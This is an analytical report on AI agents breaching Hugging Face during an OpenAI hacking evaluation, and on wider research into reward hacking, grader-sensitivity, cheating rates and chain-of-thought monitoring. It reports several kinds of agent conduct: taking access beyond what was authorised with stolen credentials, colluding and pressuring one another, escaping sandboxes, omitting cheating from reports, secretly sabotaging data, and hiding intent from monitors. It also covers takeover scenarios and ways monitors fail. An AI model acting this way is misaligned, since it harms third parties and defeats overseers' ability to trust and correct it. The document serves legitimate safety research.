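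The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only these preferences, so the copies have no example of AI behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If *R* is the share of answers written in a given style, the researchers look at the gap

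*R*(grader for, leadership against) − *R*(grader against, leadership for).

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The two sets of preferences had to conflict because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preferences often attributed them to the others too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, users or a fictional European law. The gaps changed much less when the documents set those other parties against each other. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents,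 all the gaps should have grown, so that explanation is unlikely. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

The method also worked in a test of something more important than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
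|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could be more honest than the early one, but only if it believed that honesty would score well.

The experiment shows that changing a model's beliefs about the grader caused it to act differently. The o3 evidence that training increased this sensitivity is more limited, because it comes from a before-and-after comparison within a single run. The researchers looked for other explanations, including longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found none that accounted for the change.

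They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, using reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the models could edit the tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15. Each model was compared with the same model without the extra training, so this is fairly strong evidence that the training caused the change. But it does not show whether the change came from rewarding cheating or would have followed from a large amount of reinforcement learning on any coding task.

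These tests mostly used short programming tasks, unlike the days-long runs in which agents attacked Hugging Face. On complex tasks the models often failed to recall the invented facts, so a small gap may only mean that the method worked badly. Højmark and colleagues point to similar signs in a more recent model. According to Anthropic's safety document for Claude Fable 5, the model's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, which suggests that the model had been using that representation to score well.

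### Cheating without much reinforcement learning

One objection to this view is that models cheat even when reinforcement learning played a small part in their training. On the harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o cheated about 4% of the time, roughly as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more such training, cheated on the standard tasks. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3 on the standard tasks, but less than six times as often on the harder ones.

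The objection refutes the claim that reinforcement learning is the only source of cheating, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. The first 1% of cheats in the numerical illustration could have come from shortcuts that the model had presumably seen in human writing, or from others it found while exploring its sandbox. Reinforcement learning can then make occasional cheating frequent. The cheating on harder tasks also fits this account, because honest attempts are less likely to succeed on them. But if some cheating is present from the start, developers can't remove it all just by tightening their training graders. The MiMo developers also turned examples of cheating into extra training data, which they gave the model at an earlier stage to discourage cheating.

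The quality of the test still matters. Thaman also ran the benchmark with stricter checks and less access to the grader's files, which cut cheating from 6.5% of attempts to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. People who blame the benchmarks can fairly say that this improvement required no change to any model, and that a leaky training environment is itself a badly built test. The two views overlap here, but a benchmark maker can't undo a habit a model has already learned.

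### What an independent test would need

Nobody outside OpenAI has repeated its training analysis, and METR's investigation did not cover it. In late July, before finishing that investigation, METR set out what a full one should involve. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said outside researchers should be able to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data with AI classifiers to count how often similar incidents occurred. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model differs.

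Removing data is more complicated in reinforcement learning than it sounds, because the model produces most of the data itself. If researchers delete a successful cheat from the first day, the model will behave slightly differently on the second, and all its later attempts will change. They would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the cheating spread and train again with a filter running. A convincing test would need at least three versions:

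- one trained exactly as before
- one in which cheats that the filter catches have no effect on the model
- one that loses the same number of randomly chosen successful attempts, in case the loss of data is what changes the behaviour

The researchers would then give all three versions new tasks with loopholes, including some impossible ones. If the filtered version cheated much less than the other two, rewarded cheating would be a cause. If all three cheated equally often, either the cheating would have another cause or the filter would have missed too many cheats. The researchers would need to train each version several times, because training involves chance.

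Researchers already do parts of this with small models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by returning the expected values. It also trains other models in a version of the same environment with every loophole patched, a control that the comparison of Redwood's models lacks, and repeats the training four or five times for each condition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also measures cheating on problems the model has not trained on, before and after training gpt-oss-20b in hackable environments. It found that training a model to have a particular character beforehand did not prevent reward hacking.

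Such experiments can show that the mechanism works, but not how much of the Hugging Face attack it explains. To find that out, researchers would need OpenAI's internal model, its training tasks and enough computing power to repeat part of the training run. OpenAI has restricted access to the model and is already changing how it trains new ones. It is using additional reward models to discourage misaligned behaviour across more of its reinforcement learning, setting thresholds for intervening in a run when such behaviour appears, and adding safety material to pretraining. If its next models cheat less, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible unless OpenAI also trains some versions without these changes.

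## Whether the cases are a warning about losing control of AI

OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" caught on, but people use it to mean different things. OpenAI treats the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards", which implies that better safeguards are the main remedy. Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who investigated the attack, worries more about what the agents were trying to do, because safeguards may not hold back stronger agents with the same aims. Sceptics reply that the agents had no agenda of their own, and that OpenAI ran unreliable software without watching it.

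### The case for a warning

Cotra set out her view in an essay after the investigation and in a long interview on 1 September. Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, gave the interview the subtitle "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." People who share this view reason roughly as follows:

1. The agents put their score above their instructions. They had orders to use one particular flaw, and many attacked Hugging Face although they recognised that it was out of bounds.
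2. They cooperated, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone.
3. They gained access that nobody had given them, first to OpenAI's package server, then to other companies' machines and finally to one of OpenAI's research clusters.
4. The next agents will be more capable. If they have the same motives, they will find more openings and be harder to catch.

Much of the new evidence in METR's report concerns the second step. The agents developed their own conventions for sharing equipment, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. To learn how the grader worked, agents also built tripwires, programs that would send information back to the message board after an agent had submitted its answer. Several agents agreed to set these off by submitting early, giving up their own chances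 for the group. The sacrifice was limited, because recruiters looked for agents that had already seen their flags and expected to fail anyway.

OpenAI describes how this kind of cooperation could override an agent's doubts. One agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it should not, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a deadline of six minutes.

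The fourth step is a forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded in May that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is a group of agents that keeps running inside a company without its permission. Cotra expects that within six months of her essay, by about the end of February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a more serious one hidden. In her scenario, the agents then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gradually gains control of how the company builds its next systems.

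Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, quotes the boldest sentence of Cotra's essay, which says the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. Cotra is describing how close the attack seems to a takeover, not the probability of one. Her impression also depends on comparing the attack with the cases that were public at the time, such as agents editing test files. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quotes an employee's remark, reported by Time magazine, that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". If the remark is right, part of the apparent jump comes from outsiders not having known about those incidents, and the real trend may be less steep.

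Several organisations have drawn similar conclusions, with less precise forecasts. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the policy institute IAPS, calls the attack a clear warning shot and expects more significant incidents. The security think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the damage was limited, but that nothing guarantees it will be next time. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by 80,000 Hours, puts a possible global catastrophe from loss of control 1 to 10 years away. The group has ranked this risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so the incidents did not change its mind.

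IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) grades incidents on a scale of loss of control, rather than treating them as either a warning of catastrophe or a false alarm. It places three of the summer's cases at Level 2.

### The sceptics' account

Some of the disagreement is about words. Moody, writing on the technology site Techdirt, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and hides important issues. A month earlier, Ahmed (2026) asked in *‘Going rogue’* whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human. But Moody takes the incidents seriously, and he admits that it is hard to describe agents that pressed each other into making sacrifices without using human words.

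Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, goes further, saying the models had not developed an agenda of their own, in a comment to the press that Bode relays in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. Bode also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated completed steps, produced reams of incoherent commands and covered their tracks badly. This clumsiness is a good reason not to imagine a mastermind, but it is less reassuring about the next attack, since the agents still ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

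In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offers a technical explanation. He describes an agent as a simple loop in which a program prompts a language model for the next step, carries out the answer, reports the result to the model and prompts it again. The model has learned to produce plausible text, but a plausible plan may not be an acceptable one. In a chatbot this leads to invented quotations, but in a loop with hacking tools the program acts on each plausible suggestion. A junior engineer would understand that the point of the exercise is to test a server, but for a model, stealing the answers may be just as plausible a plan. Newport thinks the later stages of training are too crude to fix this.

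Newport compares the result to strapping a garden strimmer to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, people would blame whoever attached the strimmer rather than say the dog had gone rogue. He also points out that some very capable systems, such as DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, cause no such trouble. So high capability alone doesn't explain the attack. But AlphaFold does one job and has no command line, and the warning is about agents that can take many kinds of action.

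Newport's explanation fits some of the evidence badly. OpenAI quotes an agent that described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then argued for it anyway. The model could evidently produce the norm a junior engineer would follow, so a missing norm can't be the whole problem.

Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* gives two reasons to distrust such quotations. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and models that read about AI in their prompts tend to echo science fiction. Both are fair points that weaken any claim about the agents' motives, but they do little to weaken the rest of the case, because the messages, the stolen credentials and the faked command results are records of what agents did. One reader replied to Newport that describing agents as having beliefs and goals is useful because it gives testable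 predictions, such as that agents would have behaved differently had they not expected a judge. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues support this, since changing what a model believed about its grader changed what it did.

Newport first explained the "swarm" as ordinary delegation, in which one loop starts others to keep its prompts short. On 1 September, after reading METR's report more closely, he also corrected this account, adding that OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate loops. The correction matters because the swarm, unlike delegation, was not something developers had designed. Newport notes that others have suggested the model's training in cooperation made the messages somewhat predictable.

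The sceptics are often at least as critical of OpenAI as the people who see a warning in the cases. Newport calls the tests "spectacularly negligent". He wants the companies to stop running such loops and regulators to impose strict liability for the damage. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, likewise compares the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory and blames the developers' weak controls. Cotra also wants rules enforced on every company.

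### Whether a narrow goal is less dangerous

Both sides mostly agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. Buckley and Newport regard an agent without its own agenda as a faulty tool. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, accept that agents pursue the tasks they receive, but see that as the danger. They group the attack with the cases of an agent that deleted a company's database during a routine task and another that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings.

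Theorists of AI risk have long argued that many different goals call for the same means, such as information, access and computing power. They call this instrumental convergence. Their usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that does enormous harm because it pursues nothing except making paperclips. As a reader of Newport's first article pointed out, this AI doesn't go rogue either, since it does what its makers built it to do. The warning has always covered AIs with narrow goals, so showing that the agents had a narrow goal does not refute it.

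The attack gives some support to this theory. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might help the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. The narrow goal also set no clear stopping point. Agents had a method for calculating any flag within hours, but kept going for days because they could not be sure the grader would accept it.

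But the goal did limit the agents in one respect. The main coordinator sent agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the machines that ran ExploitGym. They found none, and the coordinator then seemed to drop the attack, though METR cautions that the coordinator's transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. An agent seeking power for its own sake would presumably have stayed. The agents also rarely tried to deceive people, which Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt stresses in a summary of the findings that METR and Redwood published.

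A narrow goal therefore probably makes a deliberate, patient takeover less likely. But it did little to protect Hugging Face, which happened to hold something the agents treated as necessary for their goal.

### Whether the tests resemble normal use

OpenAI stresses in its technical report that its products have safeguards that the agents in these tests lacked. It maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. METR did not investigate this, but thinks the missing safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. In a later OpenAI experiment, the product set-up greatly reduced such attacks. Together, these assessments and the experiment are good evidence that a customer's agent is much less likely to carry out such an attack.

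Sceptics also stress that hacking was the assigned task. That is true of ExploitGym, but agents at OpenAI had already behaved similarly when given other work. The agent that tried to break out on 8 May had a spreadsheet to complete. On 13 May an agent that needed a file of protein data searched Hugging Face for it, using a login token that a user had accidentally made public. On 26 May agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One then built a small web proxy there, a program that passes on requests to other sites. OpenAI describes this as part of an unrelated research workload and says it has no evidence of a connection to the July attack. The hacking assignment may well explain why the July attack was far larger than these incidents, but it can't explain why the agents in the earlier cases looked for a way around their restrictions.

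Customers' agents may also be the wrong comparison, because Cotra's scenario takes place inside an AI company, before a model's release. Tests and normal conditions overlap there because developers train and test their strongest models on their own research systems, which are the systems the agents broke into. IAPS notes that no US federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents.

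### Whether containment can keep pace

In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called focusing only on securing the test environment a "losing battle". A developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but six months later it will have more capable agents looking for holes.

A simple calculation shows how scale and cooperation affect this. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and each has a chance *p* of getting past one layer of security. The chance that at least one succeeds is

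1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000.

If there are two independent layers and the agents can't communicate, a single agent has to beat both, so *p*² replaces *p*. If the agents share what they learn, one can open the first layer for all of them and another can open the second, so the chance is the square of the whole expression.

| Chance that one agent beats one layer | One layer | Two layers, agents isolated | Two layers, agents share |
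|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.0001% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 1% | over 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is relevant to both sides of the dispute. A second layer protects very well against isolated agents, even fairly skilled ones. Once agents can share discoveries, much of that protection disappears, and a tenfold improvement in skill can turn a small risk into a large one. On this reasoning, a message board is a serious security failure even before any attack.

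The calculation leaves out detection, where the sceptics have their best evidence. Thousands of attempts are easy to notice. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in May and again in June, and the traffic eventually knocked out a server. Ordinary vigilance would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because someone could have stopped the tests at any of those points.

Monitoring may not be enough for long. In October, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents and found a number of new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had found several. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring chains of thought, but Nolan reports that the company's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found a substantial decline in how much that model's reasoning reveals about possible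 misbehaviour. Agents that set out to fool human investigators, instead of an automatic grader, might also be far less conspicuous.

The two sides propose different remedies. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough, and that developers have to fix the training, which nobody yet knows how to do. Newport wants a person to work through security problems by talking with a model, so that no program carries out the model's suggestions unchecked. This would contain the danger, but as one of his readers objected, people can't approve every step when agents do this much work. Developers want long-running agents because such agents need little supervision.

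### How independent the inquiry was

Much of the evidence for both readings comes from METR and Redwood's investigation, so it matters how freely they could work. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. Nolan reports that he compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation where the wreckage is already gone and investigators get a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that the investigation's limited scope deeply concerned him. On 9 September, Blumenthal asked the company whether it had denied the investigators any information and why it had supplied data for such a short period.

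The investigators disclosed most of these limits themselves, and their account is more favourable to OpenAI. The original plan allowed only two days on site, but OpenAI twice invited them back. They spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" and stand by their conclusions.

Wildeford's comparison is fair about the time and partly fair about the wreckage. OpenAI had locked away the main model, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the company rebuilt its package server on 6 July. But OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so some earlier records may still exist. The records for the week of the attack were nearly complete.

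Access is probably a bigger source of pressure on METR than money. METR took no fee, and Moody notes that it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that groups like METR depend on a company's goodwill for their next investigation and have to consider how much scrutiny they can risk. He would prefer to have dozens of people with no such relationship investigate, with as much time and access as they need. METR's admission about its drafting and redactions partly supports his point.

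This dependence seems to have affected which questions were asked more than how they were answered. The report is unflattering to OpenAI and includes evidence of tampered transcripts that the company's own summary left out. But OpenAI added one of the seven questions, on whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the questions of whether similar incidents were common and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, as well as the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Those topics would help most in judging how close the company came to losing control.

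### METR's proposal for deeper inquiries

METR had described a more thorough kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's report in May had already documented 44 such incidents.

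An investigation would first establish what happened: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further under other conditions. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause or only the symptoms. A quick inquiry could publish the basic facts while the longer one continued.

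The August investigation met some of these conditions and missed others.

| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with a little over 90% of the activity on the board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
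| Search the training data, and ideally retrain without parts of it | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on site |

The proposal depends on companies agreeing to it. Platformer points out that US law did not require OpenAI to publish as much as it did. Blumenthal cites the affair to support his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. The European Union already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the German wiki, but would not say when. A regulator can learn from such reports that something has happened, but METR's investigators would also need a company to hand over its transcripts and let them run its models.

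## Whether agents know they are breaking the rules, and whether they say so

Investigators want transcripts partly because they may show what an agent understood when it broke a rule. There are three separate questions: whether the agent represents the action as forbidden, meaning that it has this information and can use it; whether that stops it; and, if it goes ahead, whether it reports what it did. An agent that misread the rules needs clearer ones, but one that understood them and broke them anyway probably needs different training. If agents don't report their own cheating, evaluators need another way to find it.

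### AISI's study of five models

The broadest evidence comes from a study that AISI published in July 2026. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent must find a flag in a simulated environment, for instance by exploiting a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. The agent is supposed to hack, but only within each task's scope and rules. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI examined 475 runs for each of five models.

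A language model acting as a monitor read the trajectories and marked whether the agent had tried to cheat, and at which step. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also checked the monitor against cheats that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the results. (It gives the number of runs only for GPT-5.4, but the others follow from the percentages.)

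| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt | Number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

If the runs were independent, chance could move each rate by two or three percentage points either way. The order of the three OpenAI models therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. The methods also differed, with the OpenAI models mostly attacking systems outside the task or searching the internet for solutions, and the Claude models more often getting around their sandbox restrictions.

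The most extreme attempt came on a task that no agent could solve because AISI had accidentally misconfigured it. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently mention their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Leaving out an action is worse than defending it, because a defense at least shows the evaluator where to look. AISI found that models often described a forbidden action as allowed, and thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The model may occasionally have been right, since the monitor can make mistakes.

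Misunderstanding can't explain every case, though. According to the news site Forkast, AISI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out cheating in its summaries for users, but described the same strategies as cheating in its chain of thought.

A direct question can sometimes reveal what a summary omits. Anthropic describes a case in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment it was helping to run. The model secretly replaced some of the experiment's data with zeros and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only when the researchers asked it directly to vouch for the work. Several other models also interfered without permission, but disclosed it. This was sabotage rather than cheating on a test, and one model's answer is weak evidence, but asking takes very little effort.

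The chain of thought also did not reliably reveal cheating. AISI had full access to the reasoning of only three of the five models. The Decoder reports that in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases, the reasoning showed no sign of an unauthorised action. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning at all in 87% of its cases, because it decides before each action how much to write, if anything. Missing reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding something, but anyone reading only Opus 4.7's reasoning would have missed most of its cheating.

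Models that wrote about the rules did not always follow them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether using a certain interface to a computing cluster would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes recognised a rule but made an exception for itself.

AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The monitor read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so it probably missed a larger share of the cheats that agents never wrote about. If so, silent cheating was more common than these figures suggest. The rates count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheat that this review missed. The study covers only two companies' models on one kind of work, in which the assignment is to break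 into systems, so the rates may not apply to other work.

### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

The transcripts of the Hugging Face attack contain more evidence of agents that recognised a rule and broke it. METR used AI classifiers on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their own conduct, or that of other agents, as unintended. It found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

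Such thoughts rarely changed what agents did. One noted that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI could have removed both reasons by screening out impossible tasks and keeping the agents apart. That might have prevented this attack, but it would not have made the agent less willing to disregard the rule.

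METR describes one agent that noticed another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets through a Hugging Face account. It judged this to be malicious activity and decided not to take part. Another agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided on ethical grounds not to do so, but it kept using stolen credentials.

Agents could also recognise and enforce a small rule while breaking a much larger one. One agent found email credentials in the sandbox that agents had taken over at Modal. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

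No agent alerted a person. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. One agent that had found evidence of the breach wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Some agents raised concerns on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, agents had what they took to be a channel to the organisers, and some used it to complain about cheating. The two cases differ in many other ways, including the models, so the channel may not explain the difference. But giving agents an obvious way to report problems would take little effort, though someone would have to read the reports.

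OpenAI let METR print only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others, including the reasoning of the agent that declined. METR also relied on its AI analysts to pick out many of the examples. Several direct quotations show agents recognising that the attack was out of scope, so that finding is fairly secure, but it is much less certain how many agents hesitated first.

### Telling agents not to cheat

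If agents can recognise a rule, stating it might reduce cheating. METR tested this in June 2025 by adding different requests to a task on which a model was already cheating most of the time. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to stick to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
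| A request to take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if METR had run each prompt 20 times. With 20 runs, an observed rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92%. So the differences between the prompts may be noise, and the 95% rate does not show that the request to use intended methods backfired. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour.

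The experiment doesn't show why the requests not to cheat failed. The model may not have considered its shortcut cheating, in which case such a request would have had little effect, or it may have recognised the shortcut as cheating and taken it anyway. Testing a rule that names the forbidden action would help distinguish these explanations.

Later tests included such rules, and agents still broke them. Every task in AISI's study had rules, yet each model tried to cheat in roughly one in thirteen to one in seven runs. Google DeepMind's instructions forbade cheating, but 14% of the agents used the exploit. These rates are far below 70%, but they don't show that instructions now work better, because METR had chosen a task on which the model cheated unusually often, and AISI's figures include no runs without rules for comparison. Kouremetis gave his models no instruction against cheating, and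 about 15% of their attempts passed by cheating. AISI's rates are slightly lower, even though they include failed attempts to cheat. This is at most a hint that rules help, because the tasks and most of the models were different.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a clearer failure. The researchers used an agent from an official Google tutorial, whose standing instructions included an explicit rule. When a tool returned something unexpected, the model restated the rule in its reasoning and recognized that it could comply safely by refusing. It then broke the rule, hid this from the user and reasoned about what evaluators would be able to see. A single scenario can't show how often this happens. But clearer wording would probably not have helped, because the rule was unambiguous and the model had restated it.

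What the model expects to be rewarded for may matter more than the wording. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that agents are more likely to follow a rule if they expect someone to enforce it. But the ExploitGym agents expected a judge to enforce the rules, and many responded by trying to deceive it.

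OpenAI's product set-up had a much larger effect on attacks than any request in METR's table had on reward hacking. But the set-up combines instructions with technical restrictions, so OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

Clear rules are useful even when agents break them. NIST recommends putting them in task prompts partly because this makes comparisons between models more accurate. Clear rules also make it easier to tell whether an agent disobeyed or misunderstood.

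### Reading the reasoning, and penalising it

An agent's reasoning can reveal cheating that is hard to see in its actions. For example, an edit to a helper function may look like ordinary programming until one reads that its purpose is to fool a test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker, describes models in training that wrote openly about cheating. In one excerpt that Rogero reprints, a model wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward hacking episodes.

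Baker and colleagues found that trying to train such sentences away can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps cheating. In this kind of training, a monitor reads the model's reasoning and lowers the reward whenever it detects talk of cheating.

The reason is that the penalty applies to the talk. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 5% of the time, a cheat always passes, and the monitor takes away the whole reward if the reasoning mentions cheating. The average rewards are then:

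- 0.05 for an honest attempt
- 0 for a cheat that the model writes about
- 1 for a cheat that it doesn't mention.

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores best, which here is silent cheating. The penalty would reduce cheating only if the model couldn't cheat without writing about it, or if a separate check caught silent cheating from the model's actions alone.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. That model did not go into any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

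If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, the figures together imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Openly discussed hacks fell by about 10%, and the count of suspicious words fell by 61%. Someone who relied on either measure would have thought the model was improving, although it was hacking more often and the number of silent hacks had roughly quadrupled.

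In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, and mentions of hacking there stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since ordinary reinforcement learning can also increase hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

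That policy may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, reports that penalising a model for mentioning in its final answer that it had cheated also stopped its reasoning from mentioning the cheating. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) A developer who penalises embarrassing admissions to users could therefore lose the admissions in the reasoning too. It is still uncertain whether this happens in large models on realistic tasks.

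Developers can also train against the chain of thought by mistake, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several cases. In the most recent, according to the post, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This makes it harder to interpret a chain of thought from one of those models that shows no sign of misbehavior. Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem and notes that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. But GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning was silent in 40% of AISI's cases, so not penalizing the chain of thought evidently doesn't guarantee that it is a full account.

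The Hugging Face agents offer some support for not training on chains of thought. They put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, but METR found that they made little effort to falsify their chains of thought, which a judge reading the whole transcript would also have seen. METR isn't sure why. One of its guesses is that OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, so the models had no reason to learn to hide things from a grader there.

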